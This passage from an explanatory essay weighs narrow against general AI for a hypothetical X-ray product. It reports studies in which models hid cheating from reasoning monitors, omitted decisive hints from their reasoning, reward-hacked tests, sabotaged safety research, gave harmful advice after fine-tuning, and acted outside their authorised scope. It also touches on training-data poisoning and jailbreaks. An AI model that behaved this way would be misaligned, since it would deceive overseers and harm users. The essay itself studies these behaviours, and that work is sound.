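Explaining one answer is also easier than explaining a model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that when features overlap, the weights appear to connect unrelated features. A researcher can avoid this problem by tracing a single answer, but has to deal with it to explain what the model will do in general. A regulator would want the general explanation. The more features a model packs together, the more of these false connections there are likely to be.

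### Narrow systems that are hard to read

Researchers have fully decoded small networks that do one thing. The *Small Mathematical Worlds* study cites modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, as a case in which others recovered the algorithm a network had learned. But modular arithmetic has a short description, and nobody has a short description of how to play chess well, even though chess is also a single task.

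AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that simple formulas could pick out many human chess concepts from the network's activity. This method finds only the concepts that someone thinks to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for unfamiliar concepts and turned them into practice positions. Four grandmasters got better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's moves. So this specialised network contained ideas that were new to some of the world's best players, and extracting a few of them took a research project.

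Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found a similar pattern in ESM-2, a model trained only on protein sequences. In any one layer, at most 46 neurons clearly matched a known biological concept. A sparse autoencoder found up to 2,548 features that did, which suggests that most of the concepts were in superposition. Elhage and colleagues add that if AlphaFold discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first. Better tools wouldn't completely solve that problem, because biologists would still have to work out what the feature meant.

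All of these systems are about as specialised as a system can be, measured by the number of tasks users can request. Their opacity comes from how much there is to know about chess or proteins. Reading chest X-rays is probably more complex than clock arithmetic and less complex than protein folding, and keeping the X-ray reader narrow wouldn't reduce that complexity.

### Reading what a model writes

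Many general language models write out their reasoning, which gives doctors a kind of evidence that AlphaZero can't. If a model reports a thin line near the top of the left lung, the doctor can look for it, whereas a system that outputs only "collapsed lung, 87%" gives the doctor no reasoning to check.

Reading a model's reasoning can also help developers catch bad behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one language model to monitor another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it could see the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it could continue to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning.

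The written reasoning may also leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI said the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

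The doctor can still check the line near the left lung against the image, even if it wasn't the real reason for the answer. But the doctor can't tell from the text whether the model would have answered differently without the line. As with a narrow system, a researcher has to test that by changing the image or the network's internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes.

Adding a language model to the old X-ray reader as a separate module wouldn't solve this. The language model could write a fluent explanation of a collapsed lung after seeing only the reader's finding, but the explanation would contain no information about how the reader reached that finding.

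## Experiments on how training in one area changes behaviour elsewhere

Training a model on one task can make it forget skills it needs for others. Since early 2025, researchers have found that narrow training can also make a model more likely to deceive its users or give them dangerous advice. A hospital could easily miss such a change in an updated X-ray assistant if it tested only how well the assistant reads scans.

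### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code and did not warn the user about it. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

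They then asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some of these answers, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

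They compared the result with three other kinds of training:

| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions |
| --- | --- |
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Harmful answers 20% of the time |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Examples of obeying harmful requests | The model obeyed more harmful requests, but didn't become broadly harmful |

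The third row is the most informative because the code was the same, which shows that insecure code isn't harmful training material in every context. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program seems malicious in a way that writing a flawed example for a teacher doesn't.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the training data, every model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers more often, including models that had seemed unaffected. The researchers also trained models that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word.

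The eight questions were chosen to bring out bad behaviour, so the 20% rate does not apply to ordinary conversation. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### Why the change spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

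Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text written by many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to give bad advice, and one way this can happen is by strengthening a malicious character, or persona, that the model can already imitate. That persona also behaves badly in other situations, so the model gets worse in areas the new data didn't cover.

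A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model writes as one of three characters: a careful assistant, a decent person who writes bad code, or someone who wants to do harm. The careful assistant writes insecure code 2% of the time, and the other two write it 90% of the time. Each character has a weight, which is the chance that the model writes as that character. Each insecure training example multiplies a character's weight by that character's chance of writing such code, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%.

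| | Careful assistant | Decent but bad at code | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 98% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| After one example | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| After two examples | 2% | 24% | 73% |
| After many examples | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The last two characters are equally likely to produce the examples, so the malicious one stays three times as likely as the decent one. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would have written it equally often and the weights wouldn't have changed, which matches the teaching example. Real training adjusts parameters gradually and doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation suggests why broad misbehaviour might be easier to cause than narrow misbehaviour, as one study cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues. That would happen if pretraining text contains more villains than decent people who write insecure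 code.

### Evidence from inside the models

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features inside GPT-4o that match these characters. They compared the model before and after training on bad advice, and picked out the features that had become more active. They then tested the most promising ones by changing the model's activity directly:

new activity = old activity + strength × the feature's direction

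The feature with the largest effect normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning up this "toxic persona" feature with a positive strength made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and turning it down with a negative strength made the misaligned models behave better. Among the models examined, the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one.

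*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Broad pretraining may therefore teach a model the characters that narrow training later brings out.

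These tests show that the features can cause harmful behaviour, but not that training always produces it through them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two experiments by Drake and Eberstadt with conflicting results. When they removed a persona direction throughout training with a small adapter, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task. Removing a random direction only lowered it to 4.4%. But when they trained all of a model's parameters while pushing its activity away from the persona direction, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. They attribute the rise to training overcompensating for the push. So the feature seems to matter, but developers can't rely on suppressing it during training to prevent misalignment.

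### Reversing the change with good data

The harm was easy to reverse in at least one case. Wang and colleagues gave 120 examples of secure code to the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs. Its rate of harmful answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after the extra training. The model trained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good data from another area had mostly stopped the harm from spreading, but it had not removed the original habit of writing insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Rao and colleagues repeatedly misaligned and repaired models,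 and concluded that the evidence for both the effect and its repair is weaker than earlier papers had reported.

A developer would do better to catch bad data before training. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, and found harmful answers when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before their behavioural test detected a problem. Checking that feature could give an early warning, at least for misbehaviour that researchers already know how to look for.

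Most of these experiments used bad examples written by a language model. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. This is mildly reassuring for the X-ray company, whose labels probably contain ordinary human mistakes, although none of these experiments used scans.

### When cheating on tests spreads

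Besides bad training data, another possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task. For example, it might change a test so that its broken program passes.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat on tasks affects a model's other behaviour. They first trained models on factual information about reward hacks, then gave them tasks on which cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises the experiment.

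The team reduced the spread with a version of "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions ask for the bad behaviour. This fits the persona account, because a careful assistant might also exploit a test if asked to.

The Anthropic models had learned about reward hacks before they were trained on tasks they could cheat on, which made cheating more likely. Wang and colleagues found that misbehaviour spread less widely when models learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models gave no harmful answers on the main test, so a developer who ran only that test would have called them safe, but they became more deceptive, invented more facts and did more to undermine human oversight.

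### Why this isn't evidence against widening a specialist

All these experiments started with a general model and added narrow training. They show that changing one behaviour in a broad model can change others, but not that a specialist starts to misbehave when its developer adds more tasks. To test that, researchers would have to train a narrow system and a broad one on the same flawed data and compare their behaviour on the tasks they share.

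The original X-ray reader can't give harmful advice, such as suggesting that someone hire a hitman, because it outputs only a list of findings. Training it on wrong labels would make it miss more collapsed lungs, which is serious but relatively easy to measure. If the company rebuilt the reader on a general language model, wrong labels might also affect how it wrote reports or answered questions. The company would then need to test those behaviours after every update, even one that concerned only X-rays.

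The low rates of misalignment in weaker models don't settle the question either, because weaker models aren't necessarily trained on fewer kinds of task. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models that Betley's team tested, is also a general chat model.

### Good conduct can spread as well

The same links between behaviours can also help developers. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two OpenAI models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations about health, and rewarded answers that were honest, cautious and open to correction. They tested both models on behaviour outside health.

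| Test (higher is better) | Usual training | With 5% health conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not being deceptive in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Answering questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Avoiding general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The model trained on the health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests, and 14 of those gains were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one. The improvement in the last row of the table could be due to chance.

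Good conduct also spread in the other direction. A model trained in good conduct in several areas, but not health or science, improved on health tests. A control experiment suggests the rewards, rather than the topics, caused the improvement. When the researchers kept the same multi-topic conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they compared.

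Some of the gain might come from refusing more often. A model trained on good conduct in many areas, including health, refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the model with the usual training. On everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on questions that both models answered, the model trained on good conduct still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. A hospital would have to decide whether the better conduct was worth the extra refusals.

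The training may also give some protection against emergent misalignment. When the researchers later trained this model to give bad medical advice, its score for avoiding general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had never had reinforcement learning. That isn't a fair comparison, because any long run of reinforcement learning might have made the first model harder to change.

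All of these results come from OpenAI testing its own models, partly with tests that outsiders can't run. But 16 of the 53 tests used for the multi-area model drew on data from real use, and the model improved on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 over all 53 tests, so the benefit in practice may be smaller than the overall average.

The study suggests that breadth has a practical advantage, since a developer may not need to teach honesty separately for every task. It doesn't show that broad systems behave better than narrow ones, because these models were general too.

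### Broad training and unfamiliar images

Reliability also depends on how well a system handles distribution shift, which is a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. For example, an AI system that reads X-rays might perform well at the hospitals that supplied its training images but poorly at one with a different scanner.

The classic evidence that breadth helps comes from CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford and colleagues trained it to match 400 million web images with their captions. On ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, CLIP and a standard classifier trained on ImageNet both scored about 76%. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard classifier scored about 25% and CLIP about 60%. When the researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine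 points, but its average accuracy on unfamiliar image collections fell slightly.

CLIP differed from the standard classifier in its size, training method, use of captions and variety of training images. Fang and colleagues examined these differences separately in 2022 and found that the variety of images accounted for most of CLIP's advantage.

Later work makes the result look less impressive. The large collection of web images used to train CLIP already contained many sketches and paintings, so these styles weren't really new to it. In 2024 Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained versions of CLIP on web images without such pictures and found that much of CLIP's success on unusual styles had come from seeing similar images in training.

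On this evidence, broad data helps mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar, so the benefit depends on the kind of breadth. The X-ray company would probably gain more from training on images from many scanners and patient groups than from training on conversation. Those images could make its X-ray reader more reliable without adding any tasks to the product.

### Leaving a capability out

A developer who wants a broad model without one particular ability can try to keep that ability out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with the relevant text filtered out. To measure the result safely, they asked the models harmless questions about related biology.

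The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back those it classified as harmless, which nearly halved the number removed at that stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. All the models trained on the same total amount of text, so differences in their results can't be explained by the filtered models training on less.

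The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording. The researchers found no overall drop in performance on subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading. This is good evidence that a model can lack one body of knowledge without becoming worse at everything else.

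The model may still have lost something. A word list that includes "pathogen" will also flag plenty of useful medical writing, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect. A company building a medical assistant would have more reason to worry about this than one building a tool for lawyers.

The filtered models also stayed well behind the ordinary one in knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after it was learned. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore what filtering had kept out, but it quickly undid the suppression. Similarly, a little retraining often brought back part of a skill that Michaud's team had tried to remove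 from its pruned networks.

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't much training for a determined attacker, though they expect good data to be expensive to collect. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied with a question. Suppression helped with that, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied information, because it could give approved users access to a sensitive library and keep it from everyone else.

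These models were small, handled only text and had no training as chat assistants, so the results may not carry over to a leading general model.

Filtering training data seems to work less well for controlling a model's conduct than for limiting its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suspect that a model needs some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas precise technical facts come from a few documents that a developer can remove. If so, deleting all the villains that Vetter's team found in web text might not prevent emergent misalignment, and might make a model worse at recognising bad behaviour. Nobody in these studies tested this by training a model without the villains.

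## Whether a broad system can be specified, tested and certified

A hospital needs some assurance about an AI system before using it on patients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this assurance is easier to get for a narrow system. They say that broad systems are easier to attack, and that engineers can better check and confine a system made of separate parts. They add that a narrow task is easier to specify, which means stating precisely what the system must do, on which inputs, and what it must not do.

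### Attacks on large and broad models

Part of their security argument concerns the number of parameters rather than the number of tasks. To stop a model from revealing its training data, a developer can use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide the influence of any single record. The noise has to cover every parameter. If the noise on each parameter has a typical size of 1, its total length (the square root of the sum of the squares) is about 100 for a model with 10,000 parameters and about 32,000 for one with a billion. The larger model may therefore lose more accuracy for the same privacy.

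Larger models also make it easier for an attacker to do harm by planting false training data. Each training example produces a proposed change to every parameter, and the usual defence discards examples whose changes are far from the average. Suppose the changes from genuine examples typically differ from the average by 1 unit on each of 10,000 parameters, in random directions. Their distance from the average is then about 100. An attacker's examples can also differ by 1 unit on every parameter, but always in the direction that does the most harm. Their distance is about the same, so the defence can't distinguish them from genuine examples. If they make up 1% of the data, they move the average by 0.01 on each parameter, which is a distance of 1 across all 10,000. With a single parameter, the same attack would move the average by only 0.01. A defence could look for directions in which too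 many examples agree, but a larger model has more directions to search.

Both of these arguments are about scale, so they apply just as much to a giant recommender that offers a single service.

A broad system is trained on more varied data, which makes planted examples harder to spot. The difficulty depends on whether the developer knows what to look for. O'Brien's team could filter out a dangerous topic with little compute because they had a list of technical terms to search for, but an attacker would avoid anything on such a list.

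An open text box is another weakness because users can type instructions that make a model break its rules, which is known as jailbreaking. Longer inputs give them more room to do it. An X-ray reader that accepts only images doesn't have this problem, but an attacker can still alter an image so that the network misreads it. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) reported that there was then no reliable remedy for such attacks or for the poisoning of training data. Either can harm a system with only one task.

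### Building a system from separate parts

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to build complex systems from specialised modules that engineers can test, or even prove correct, one at a time. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It does nothing else, so researchers have been able to study it thoroughly, and almost all modern software relies on it.

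AI modules are not as fully specified as SHA-256, whose designers wrote down every step it takes. Nobody wrote the rules inside an X-ray reader. The 2020 paper on vulnerabilities also recommends giving core functions to small models that engineers can verify, but only if the verification methods work on models of that size. Even a single task can require a network that is very hard to understand, as with the chess and protein networks. A more dependable benefit of modules is that they can be replaced individually. If a hospital withdrew permission to use its scans, the company could retrain just the module that had learned from them.

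Modules also make it easier to apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each part only the access it needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that a model in use shouldn't normally have access to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. The X-ray reader needs only an image and somewhere to send its findings. An attacker who takes it over can make it report false findings but can't use it to email patients or order scans. An operator can also restrict a general model's access, but an assistant that books appointments and searches medical records needs more of it.

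*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) formalises access control for AI agents. It defines a game that tests whether a system works properly when not under attack and whether it withstands an adversary. The researchers also prove that a designer can soundly treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate modules, and they recommend doing so to anyone who wants measurable security. But such a proof shows only that the whole is secure if its parts are, so someone still has to establish that each part is secure.

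The idea of using many limited systems has a longer history in work on very advanced AI. Most writers had pictured such an AI as a single mind pursuing goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking instead about the services AI systems provide by performing tasks. Sotala (2020) defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superhuman translation would count, even though it requires a detailed understanding of history, science and engineering. The proposal is therefore as much about autonomy as about breadth, because it limits what a system can do and for how long, but not how much it knows.

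Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. One general model can now provide many services that might once have needed separate systems. His proposal also has a commercial difficulty, because some customers want an agent that will pursue an open-ended goal, such as making money, with hardly any supervision, and a collection of bounded services doesn't give them that.

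Joining modules also creates new failures. Suppose the X-ray company's router sends 99% of scans to the right module, that module reads 98% of them correctly, and the language model reports 99% of those findings accurately. If the errors are independent, the hospital gets a correct report in about 96% of cases (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99). Testing only the module that reads the scans would give an error rate of 2%, about half the whole system's 4%.

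Attackers can exploit the connections too. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that one module can trick another into using privileges the first doesn't have. They cite research in which a language model that answered emails automatically could spread a spam worm, because nothing checked its replies before they were sent. They still think that specialised modules make these risks easier to reason about. That seems right when there are few modules and each passes on something simple, such as a list of findings. It is less convincing when the modules exchange free text, because each module then accepts any text as input.

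### What a specification can cover

For ordinary software, some programming languages let a developer specify what input a module accepts and what it guarantees in return, and then check the code against that specification before it runs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that learned systems are poorly suited to this. Cryptographic methods can prove some things about a model, such as that its developer trained it on an approved dataset, without revealing the data. But they can't prove that the model has judged a piece of hate speech correctly, because nobody has specified what a correct judgement is.

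They give two reasons why some tasks are hard to specify. A task may be too complex, needing perhaps more than a million lines of formal description. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, is 144 pages long and still far from a formal specification. People may also disagree about the right answer, as they do about content moderation. For these cases they recommend specifying who decides and how. WeBuildAI, for example, a system for allocating food donations, gave donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity running the scheme a say in the rules.

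Narrowing a system helps with only part of its specification. The X-ray company can specify that its reader accepts one chest image from an adult and returns any of 14 named findings. It can't write a formula for which patterns of pixels show a collapsed lung, so the specification has to refer to something outside the software, such as the agreement of three radiologists. The maker of a chat assistant can specify far less, because it can't list the inputs in advance, let alone the right answers.

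A developer can also make a tool too narrow to work outside one setting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this hypertelia, a term from biology for an organ that has grown until it hinders the animal, like the heavy antlers of some deer. They expect the danger to grow as automation lets developers divide work into smaller tasks, because someone, or another algorithm, has to decide what each part should specialise in.

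### How many tests a claim needs

Without a proof, the company has to rely on tests. If a system fails on a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a system with failure rate p passes n tests without failing falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if a system passes n tests without failing, the company can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the system must pass about 3,000 tests without failing.

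| Claim: fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | Cases needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| On one task | 3,000 |
| On each of 50 tasks, with 95% confidence for each | 150,000 |
| On all 50 tasks, with 95% confidence in the whole set | About 345,000 |
| On every pair of the 50 tasks, with 95% confidence for each | About 3.7 million |

The third row is larger because testing more tasks makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. If all 50 tasks had failure rates right at the limit, two or three would probably pass a 3,000-case test by chance, so each task needs a test of about 6,900 cases. The last row covers requests that combine two tasks, such as reading a scan and then answering a question about it. There are 1,225 such pairs, and real requests can combine more than two tasks.

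The company could spread 3,000 cases over all 50 tasks, with 60 for each. If none failed, it could claim an average failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but one of the tasks might still fail 1 time in 20. Stein's theorem also gives a guarantee only for the average, not for each task.

Even a system that meets the standard may fail the test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 cases meets the standard comfortably but has just a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. The company can allow some failures if it tests more cases, but this makes testing more expensive.

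Shared skills can sometimes justify fewer tests. If a system looks for 50 findings on every chest X-ray, the company can use the same 3,000 healthy scans to test for false alarms on all 50. But to test for missed cases, the company needs scans that show each finding. If a finding appears in 1 scan in 1,000, the company would have to search about 3 million scans to collect 3,000 examples.

The company could also run fewer tests if the tasks shared one learned step and differed only in simple rules. For instance, a network might outline the heart and the chest, and ordinary code might then compare their widths. Engineers can check the code directly and concentrate their testing on the outlines. Using the same network for 50 tasks isn't enough on its own, because the network can do well on 49 and badly on the last.

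An update may require the company to test the whole system again. Training a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment, so retesting only the task that the engineers meant to change could miss it.

However narrow the system is, all of this assumes that the test cases resemble the ones it will meet in use.

### A narrow system that failed in use

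In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a model whose only task was to score each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside evaluations, including one published by Wong and colleagues in 2021, then found that it performed poorly.

These studies usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external results for the first version between 0.47 and 0.83, so at worst it did no better than guessing.

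One likely cause was that the model treated antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

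| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (score out of 100) | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

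Most alerts were still false. Of every 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. The model caught 25 of them, missed 16, and raised a false alarm on about 163 others. The figures leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet.

The thresholds show that one hospital's results may be a poor guide for another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, but hospitals often adopt such tools without doing so. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

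Even this narrow task has a disputed specification. Hospitals and researchers define sepsis in several ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the second version of its model on one of these definitions, Sepsis-3. A model can look better or worse depending on which definition an evaluator chooses.

The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies of five Epic tools, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments. The tools generally performed worse, and much less consistently, than Epic had reported.

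So a narrow system can be widely used and still be unreliable. But its narrowness helped outsiders find the problem. The model produced one number, which researchers could compare with what happened to the patient. With a general assistant, they would first have had to decide which of its thousands of uses to test.

In 2026 several general AI agents acted outside their permitted scope during tests. Reuters reported that September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These agents could also act on their own and use outside tools, so we can't attribute their behaviour to breadth alone.

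### How US regulators treat scope

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by its intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for. This suits a system with a fixed list of findings, even a long one. The FDA has cleared an Aidoc product that checks abdominal CT scans for urgent problems and runs on a single foundation model, a large model that can support many tasks. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* reports that the clearance added 11 conditions, bringing the total to 14. By the company's figures, the system detects 97% of cases of the 11 new conditions on average and correctly clears 98% of scans without them.

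These figures also show that regulators can accept a failure rate much higher than 1 in 1,000. Estimating a 97% detection rate to within about two percentage points takes roughly 280 positive scans per condition, so 14 conditions would take about 3,900 scans, which a company can realistically collect.

However, checking conditions one by one doesn't show how the whole product behaves. If each of the 14 had a 2% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, about a quarter of healthy scans would trigger at least one false alarm. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure. But the radiologist has to deal with all the alarms, and their total tends to grow with every condition the company adds.

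Generative models, which produce free text or images, fit this system less well. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative ones. In August the agency had published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather ideas rather than set policy. One difficulty, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, is that such devices may accept open-ended inputs and perform several subtasks, which makes it harder to limit their intended use.

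According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper's proposed risk scale rates software on how far it directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The scale doesn't measure breadth, so a narrow system that prescribes a dangerous drug on its own could rank above a broad one that only provides information. This seems sensible, since a hospital cares about harm rather than the number of tasks a system can do. But Covington notes that the FDA paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

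Breadth matters more when the FDA considers how to test these devices. The agency accepts that nobody can test every possible input, and it is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, safety, communication and ability to generalise. The manufacturer would then have to show that the device works in real or realistic clinical conditions, through anything from a study of old patient records to a randomised trial.

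An exam is weaker evidence of a language model's abilities than of a doctor's. An examiner can assume that a person who answers hard questions about the heart also has many basic skills that the exam doesn't cover. That assumption often fails for language models. In one case, mathematics training improved one programming score and sharply lowered another. The conflicting studies of clinical chatbots also suggest that which system scores higher can depend on the questions and on who marks the answers.

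The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options such as repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. The testing arithmetic partly supports this idea, because at a million scans a year the X-ray company handles 3,000 in a little over a day, all from patients the system serves. But the scans are useful as tests only if someone checks the answers, and any failures affect real patients.

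A company that builds on someone else's general model would still be responsible for its own product. Covington says the FDA wants the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, while the developer of the underlying model could volunteer information about that model in a confidential file. The manufacturer would also need a way to notice when the developer changes the model. An update that the X-ray company didn't ask for could cause it a serious problem by making its earlier test results out of date.

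Two companies are trying something close to the X-ray company's plan. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The status is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

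Formal rules may be a long way off. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments and planned to develop a policy. The FDA still doesn't regulate ordinary chatbots, even though people ask them for medical advice. A narrow X-ray reader therefore needs clearance, while a chatbot that will comment on any X-ray may not if its maker doesn't present it as a medical device.

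### How the EU treats scope

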